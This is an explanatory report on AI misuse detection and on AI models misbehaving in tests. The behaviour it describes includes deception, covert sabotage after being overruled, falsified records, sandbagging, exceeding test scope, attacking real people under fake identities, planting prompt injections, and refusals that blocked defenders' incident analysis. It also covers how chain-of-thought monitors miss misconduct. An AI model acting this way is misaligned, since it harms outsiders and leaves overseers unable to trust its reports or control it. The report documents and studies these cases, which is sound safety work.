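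In July the US government accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers thought the accusation lacked evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

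Anthropic has detailed evidence for its claim that these companies collected Claude's answers through fake accounts, although most of it is in private logs. Anthropic also says that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. It calls distillation itself legitimate and objects to the fraud and the lack of permission, so Tian's point that distillation is common doesn't answer the claim.

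Anthropic also claims that copying accounts for much of these companies' progress, but counting exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved a model. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the accusations to defend export controls it supports.

### From linked accounts to bans

Account-level detection starts by linking accounts that may belong to the same operation. Investigators can compare payment methods, network addresses, timing and prompt structure. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a copying network, and a shared payment card is 20 times as common in these networks as among other customers, synchronised traffic 50 times as common, and near-identical prompts 20 times as common. If the signals were independent, an account with a shared card would have a 0.2% probability of belonging to a network. Adding synchronised traffic would raise the probability to 9%, and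 adding near-identical prompts would raise it to 67%.

Even then, a third of the accounts showing all three signals would be innocent. The signals also aren't independent, because colleagues may share a company card, work the same hours and reuse the same prompts. Conversely, a single account can serve many unrelated customers. One that Anthropic investigated over a grant application for research on smallpox-like viruses turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen of them.

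The next step is to score behaviour over time. Guru and colleagues describe a system that scores each user from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so working malware with no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that malware a score above zero. The total measures how concerning the activity is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

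The number of techniques a user tried was only weakly related to the score. Lateral movement, or using one compromised machine to reach others, was a better marker. The 54 users who asked Claude for help with this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone in the study. Some of that difference may come from the scoring method, because the score includes the model's contribution to harm. Still, the difference suggests that detection should track the order of tasks as well as check each one, since a network scan is more suspicious when the user goes on to steal passwords and copy a database.

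People then investigate the suspicious clusters. For distillation, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts before acting, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. But the copying continues while Anthropic investigates, and even a large ban may not end it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. With GTG-1002, Anthropic instead banned accounts as it found them, which makes sense when hackers may be inside a victim's network.

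Sharing indicators with other companies matters because a ban from one service may only send the user to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a group may use different AI models at different stages of its work. Anthropic describes a network of fraudulent dating apps that used Claude for conversations and another company's model for profile pictures. The Chinese company Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

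Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks don't stop someone who takes over a legitimate customer's access, so verified accounts need monitoring too. In one case, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

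A provider can also make its model's answers less useful for training other models. A model's written reasoning is valuable to a copier because it shows the steps to an answer as well as the answer. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic's systems keep the full version behind an encrypted reference. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn some of these references back into full reasoning. Attackers had also been editing the text that comes before Claude's reasoning to expose it, and with Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this. Hiding the full reasoning also prevents honest developers from reading it to find out why an agent failed.

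### What threat reports can count

The most detailed public figures on AI-assisted hacking come from a study by Guru and colleagues, which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Hiding or disguising files and code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
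| Disabling security software | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and far fewer used Claude to move through a victim's network. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rise may reflect more dangerous use, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

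OpenAI's recent reports also cover other misuse, especially covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes probably Chinese accounts that wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a supposed expert institute that published copied academic work and seems to have reached few people. The October report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes another Russian campaign and an Iranian one. Scams also recur. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a Cambodian network that ran romance and investment frauds.

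None of this shows how common each kind of misuse is. Guru and colleagues studied only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The reports also omit misuse that the companies failed to detect. Suppose a service has 100 malware developers and 1,000 scammers, and it catches 80% of the developers but only 5% of the scammers. Its records will show 80 malware developers and 50 scammers, although scammers are ten times as common.

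To estimate how common misuse is, a provider would need to review a random sample of all its traffic, including accounts that no system had flagged. The sample would still miss misuse that reviewers couldn't recognise and any misuse of open models that people run on their own computers.

### Access by invitation or verification

Providers can also restrict who may use their most capable models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's safety classifiers, only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. For its other models, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders use them for work that could also help an attacker.

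OpenAI relies more on verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with looser limits for vetted users, and OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Members still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to defensive work. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI does not think it is practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

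An invitation list is easier to control, but it favours organisations the provider already knows. Verifying applicants can open access to others, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, but a larger membership gives attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to pass a check dishonestly.

There is little evidence that either approach prevents misuse. Anthropic's September report found no misuse of Fable or Mythos except for one distillation case. That is encouraging, but Fable had been public only since June, and few people could use Mythos.

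### Hugging Face's refused requests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents later turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and wanted to use language models to help reconstruct what had happened.

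Hugging Face's team first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company. GLM-5.2 came from Zhipu, which operates as Z.ai outside China and which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

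Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that restrictions like these may make people less safe, because attackers can use open models that lack them. Fable refused to proofread Willison's article about the incident and passed it to a weaker model. Hugging Face told the providers about the problem, though it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures".

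A filter that accepted attack logs from everyone would help hackers as well as defenders find out why a break-in had failed. As with biology, an identity check could help tell defenders from hackers, but mainly for teams that enrol before they need it. Hugging Face therefore advises organisations to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Smaller organisations may lack the hardware, so a fast emergency route to verification would be more useful to them.

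Hugging Face doesn't say how much time the refusals cost, and one incident can't show how often defenders run into them.

### Privacy

Account-level detection needs records that customers may not want a provider to keep. An operation like GTG-1002 unfolds over days, and investigators can't reconstruct it if the provider has deleted the prompts. Anthropic argues that offering advanced biology capabilities safely will require some data retention and identity checks on users.

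Linking accounts can also identify individuals. Anthropic traced some of the February traffic to specific DeepSeek researchers from metadata alone. The same methods could expose a journalist or dissident who uses a false name and a foreign network address for protection from their own government. An identity check would harm such users most, since their traffic may look like that of a reseller's customer.

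The September report shows how much a provider can see. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese military, was analysing footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. These customers had chosen a different company's model and probably didn't know that Anthropic would receive their data.

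Moonshot and DeepSeek would bear most of the blame for that exposure, and their customers might never have learned of it without Anthropic's investigation. But Anthropic also suggests, when discussing biological research, that what providers learn could inform governments and, in extreme cases, lead to law enforcement action. A customer might accept monitoring that blocks weapons work but object to the provider passing on what it learns about a country's research.

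Providers can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by checking payment and timing data before anyone reads a conversation, and by sharing hostile network addresses, rather than transcripts, with other companies. These measures work better against distillation than against espionage. A legitimate security firm testing a client's network may send the same rapid bursts of requests as GTG-1002 did, so an investigator may have to read the conversations and ask the supposed client whether it agreed to the test.

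## Anti-scheming training: reducing covert behaviour and testing for it

Bans and identity checks that work against people who misuse a model don't stop a model from concealing things on its own. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of whether training could reduce this concealment. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and checked whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations.

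The study's wider subject is scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides the evidence. A trader who hides it well looks law-abiding and very successful to outsiders.

This makes scheming hard to train away. If a developer penalises deception and then stops seeing it, the model may have become honest or may have become better at hiding it.

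### Covert actions

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) counted covert actions because a model's motives are hard to observe. Covert actions deliberately withhold or distort information, and include lying, secretly sabotaging useful work, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They don't require a long-term plan. The paper found no evidence that the models were proactively pursuing long-term goals of their own, and describes their covert behaviour as mostly a reaction to the situation.

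The tests created situations in which deception would help a model reach a goal, but never told it to deceive anyone. In one, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging in another evaluation. It learned that developers would not deploy it if they discovered the sandbagging, and that nobody could check its reasoning. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it worked out that the situation was a test. In rare cases it believed that nobody could check its reasoning and deliberately gave the wrong grade.

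### Training on written principles

The training method, deliberative alignment, starts with a short written specification. Its main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception, direct or indirect. The model must also report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it can't follow the rules. It may not break the rules for the sake of a greater good.

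The researchers then trained the models to read the specification and reason about it before acting. The training used a narrow set of tasks that gave the models an incentive to break a rule secretly. Afterwards, the models quoted the specification's principles in their chain of thought and applied them to new tasks.

The written principles are meant to teach the model why it should be honest. A model trained on examples of forbidden behaviour might learn only to avoid getting caught, as a person punished for cheating may. A general rule against withholding information should apply to situations that never came up in training, such as an email assistant deciding whether to mention a reply that failed to send.

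To check this, researchers working independently of one another built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The evaluations included software engineering, corporate work and game-theoretic problems, as well as kinds of misconduct that the training had not covered.

| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
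| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but some of the remaining cases were serious. In some cases the model never considered the specification, and in others it considered the rules but acted covertly anyway. Very occasionally, it invented a principle or badly misrepresented a real one.

The effect mostly persisted through further training. After the researchers gave o4-mini additional training in skills such as coding, its covert-action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. But the model began to treat the principles slightly more like suggestions.

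The researchers also tried the method on a model that was already misaligned. They first trained a copy of o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which they called "GPT-5" for realism. This made the copy more likely to act covertly even on unrelated tasks. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed the hidden goal, although further probing found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. The copy had not been trained to resist correction, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a model that behaved well during training in order to keep its goal.

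### Changing what the model believes about the test

The main difficulty with the study is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose as covert actions fell (second row of the table). A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

The researchers edited o3's chain of thought to find out whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed its reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added such reasoning, so believing it was in a test caused some of o3's good behaviour. A correlation alone wouldn't have shown this, because the most artificial scenarios might also be the least tempting.

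The table gives a rough limit on how much of the improvement test awareness could explain. If every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, its covert-action rate would have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini the equivalent figure is 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training, so awareness might account for much more of its improvement. Both figures assume that the table's two rows describe the same runs. The calculation also doesn't count cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down.

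Models can come to mention being tested more often even without anti-scheming training. In a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve abilities, such mentions rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

### Better conduct, recognised tests or poor coverage

A lower rate of covert actions could mean that the model behaves better, that it recognises more of the tests, or that the tests miss the situations in which it still misbehaves. All three explanations can be partly true, but they should lead to different results. If the model behaves better, the improvement should carry over to ordinary use. If it recognises more of the tests, the improvement should shrink as the tests become more realistic. If the tests miss some situations, a new kind of test should reveal failures that the old ones did not.

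One of OpenAI's tests used realistic conversations, in which a model might, for instance, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Anti-scheming training reduced deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller improvement than the 30-fold reduction elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't fully understand the difference and warns that the two methods of measurement aren't directly comparable. Models might have behaved better elsewhere because they recognised that they were being tested. The training might also have covered this kind of deception less well, since claiming too much credit for a coding job is quite unlike secretly breaking a rule.

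### Simulations across developers in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues, whose work on agents acting against people was discussed alongside OpenClaw, tested models from several developers in the same simulated scenarios. In one, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and its managers had overruled it.

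Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, let the training finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did. But with only 20 runs per model, a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

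Many of those ten models still overrode the people in charge. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time, so a test that counts only covert actions would record no failures.

The results also depended heavily on the scenario. In another simulation, a company founder asked for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5, which had never sabotaged the experiment covertly, tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only six. Neither scenario alone would have given a fair picture of either model. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced failures in particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find a scenario in which it fails.

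Gemini did not clearly behave better when it suspected a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the eight where it didn't. The samples are small, but they are a reason not to assume that every model responds to a suspected test as o3 did.

Language models often grade these tests, which adds another source of error. Lynch and colleagues gave several models 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed the instruction; the correct answer was always no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4% of the time when told that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, and 3.3% of the time when the prompt reversed that consequence.

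A stricter definition of compliance reduced wrong answers from Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-release model, from 85.6% to 6.7%, though in most cases the model then gave no valid label. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models may be especially likely to favour one side. In pre-release testing, it is therefore worth checking a sample of the grades by hand, particularly if the grader can infer what the grades are for.

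### Release tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, shows that the apparent improvements are now large. The first three rows below are from OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning effort.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
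| Attacked an off-limits system planted in a hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels in Apollo Research's simulation | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Serious misconduct flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so it could not have trained the model on them. The results are therefore some evidence that the model's better behaviour extends beyond the cases it saw in training. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, was not reassured. Transformer, an AI policy publication, quotes him as saying that a fall from high rates to almost zero on specific behaviours suggests "whack-a-mole", with the underlying drives left in place.

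A test by Britain's AISI gives this objection some support. AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise modelled on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra had never touched the off-limits system in OpenAI's test, yet it attacked out-of-scope targets in this different scenario. However, Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it is unclear whether that made it more likely to attack.

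Evaluation awareness was also far more common than in 2025. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

OpenAI designed the coding simulation to look like ordinary work. Each test began with part of a real conversation in which an employee had given an earlier model a task. Astra continued from there, while another model imitated the results of tool calls. When a judge model compared Astra's simulated runs with the originals, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing.

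Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When tasks in which either model showed this awareness are excluded, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But OpenAI judged misconduct from the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things, so some of the drop in flags may be misconduct that the monitor missed.

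### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that it could also fail to describe its actions accurately.

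Here the tests worked directly as a control, because no customer ever used the model. A failed test is also easier to interpret than a passed one. When a model recognises a test, or the tests cover too little, the model usually looks better than it is, so these problems are unlikely to explain a bad result. A developer could still argue that the scenarios were unrealistic, or that the model misbehaved because it treated the scenario as having no real consequences. But a delay over a false alarm does less harm than exposing every user to a model that does misbehave.

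Withholding a release doesn't protect the company itself, whose staff may already be using the model. OpenAI had partly addressed this risk after the Hugging Face incident by introducing alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds.

When a developer fixes a model that failed its tests, a later pass on the same tests is weaker evidence than a first-time pass, because the developer now knows what the tests measure. New scenarios, ideally built by outsiders after training ends, are a better check.

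Good test results also don't determine how risky a release is. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt harm and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable than its predecessors, including at getting around restrictions, and people were using it with less supervision.

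### Evidence from reasoning and activations

Most of these results depend on reading a model's chain of thought, which is often the only way to tell a deliberate omission from a mistake. This was already difficult in the 2025 study, where some reasoning ran to many pages without reaching a clear conclusion and the models sometimes used words in unusual ways.

OpenAI measures how informative the reasoning is by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first model did. The researchers know the right answer. For example, they might add a hint to a problem and ask whether it influenced the solution. The score combines two rates:

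g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

Monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and outputs, and they generally improved as the reasoning got longer. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Transformer reports that AISI found Astra could solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without writing out any reasoning.

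Longer reasoning didn't always help. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought appeared to justify them independently. A monitor reading it would probably conclude that the opinion had no effect. Astra was also much better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked, which makes that text less trustworthy as evidence.

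Developers can try to protect this evidence by not rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its reasoning. If training penalises incriminating thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, so avoiding such pressure may not be enough to protect the evidence.

A model's activations, which Anthropic's weapons filter already uses to flag harmful answers, might reveal things that the model doesn't write down. Deception is harder to detect this way, because a detector needs examples in which researchers know that the model was deceiving someone, and lies told on instruction may look different inside the model from spontaneous ones. Limited work on the internals of its recent models gave Anthropic some further reassurance about them. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is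 investigating, but Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, said after Astra's release that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

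## Claude Mythos 5 in UK cyber tests: deception aimed at real people

In July 2026, during hacking tests at Britain's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people, not fictional ones as in the simulations described above. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for it.

UK AISI was measuring how well models can hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data, the flag, in a simulated network called a cyber range. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new range with an older one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs.

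| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The five other models averaged about nine runs each. At the 95% confidence level, zero incidents in nine runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 28%, so the incident is poor evidence that those models would have behaved better.

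### Invented contributors

Most of the 19 actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt at a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target might use. The agent had found the project by searching GitHub, the code-sharing site, for subjects that matched the exercise. The project and its maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

The agent researched the people behind the project and submitted a malicious change. It then created fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code, and left prompt injections where other AI systems might read them.

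One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Such vigilance is an unreliable safeguard, since the testers in Anthropic's coding study missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown, although a maintainer reading a stranger's code has more reason to be suspicious.

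### Test conditions and containment

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents therefore didn't have to escape from anything, and none of them attacked AISI's own systems.

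AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it had not thought models with alignment training needed the instruction. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This probably encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because agents in other runs acted the same way with all the instructions they needed.

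On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, up to three days before the alert. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and if it hadn't needed to, its activity might have gone unnoticed for longer.

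### Telling the model that its target was real

In August AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that it was acting on real people. The agent had called them "personas" in its reasoning, as though they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested for AISI whether the agent had understood, by replaying the run from just before it submitted the malicious change (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

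The replays used compaction, in which an agent on a long task replaces its full history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" from the summary, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, while another model simulated the results of its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. In separate copies of the situation, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

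With about four statements added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its actions did not change. Even with all 16 statements added, it continued the attack in all 25 replays.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. This worked much better than the facts about the maintainer had, but Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

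Each replay began with the attack already under way, so the results mainly show whether the model would continue an attack, not whether it would start one. Preparing for an attack also counted as continuing it. Even so, the gap between the model's answers and its actions suggests that asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable is not a reliable check.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same gap. They all frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued it. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

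### Arguments that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common relied on a project file containing instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took this file as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers use AI assistants and keep such files. Another, circular argument was that the exercise must have a solution, so the people the model would have to deceive must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also sometimes cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

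If the clearly invalid arguments had been honest mistakes, some should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real, but none did. Lack of ability doesn't explain them either, because Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks favours conclusions that let the model continue, but this remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training data.

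Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published at the same time, also examines Mythos 5's conduct in this run and the eight others where it left the test's scope. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The two investigations were separate, but the teams shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had not been in contact.

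### Four incidents in Anthropic's own tests

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents besides AISI's, all in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

| Model | What else went wrong | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It found a login that gave it internet access | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, then used a leaked login to enter a security company's database |
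| Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into neighbouring systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model broke its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outsider's system and read one person's private information |

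PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them.

Anthropic first treated these cases as closer to operational failures because Claude had kept describing its targets as simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which AISI calls motivated reasoning, and recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm.

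The best evidence of bias comes from showing the same model the same material in a different setting. Anthropic showed the tool results from the PyPI incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its steps. Bias doesn't account for all of that difference, because the fresh copies were asked to decide while the original was working on something else. But rather than just ignoring the question, the original described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of its steps.

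Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan. When signs that the internet was real were added, the model mentioned that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. Telling the model outright that the server was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of replays Mythos 5 then looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

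Warnings also worked better when the model had read them recently. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context window, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. This may help explain why AISI's 16 statements had so little effect, since they were in a summary that was further back in the context with every turn.

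Permission was the main issue for Opus 4.7. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

A working way to abandon the task would also have helped. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before and during its intrusion. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of finding that its target was down.

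Anthropic found no cooperation between agents and no attempts to hide evidence in its four incidents. AISI's incident involved both, so it is the more serious case of deception, even though Anthropic's incidents did more damage to outside systems.

OpenAI's tests had led to a larger intrusion in July, the Hugging Face break-in described earlier. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and were trying to get the solution to their test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

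### Better training or better recognition of tests

AISI and Anthropic both built simulations to measure how often models behave this way. AISI's covered 100 hacking scenarios, and the first column below counts runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's hacking test counted any severe action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. The last column comes from Anthropic's tests on ordinary programming work.

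| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severe action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – | – |

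Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in both hacking tests, but the absolute rates are much less certain. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3% in one test and 33% in the other, probably in part because Anthropic counted many more kinds of action and the model running its simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Astra's 32% is also well above the 12% from the AISI test described in the previous section, where the instructions didn't mention internet access.

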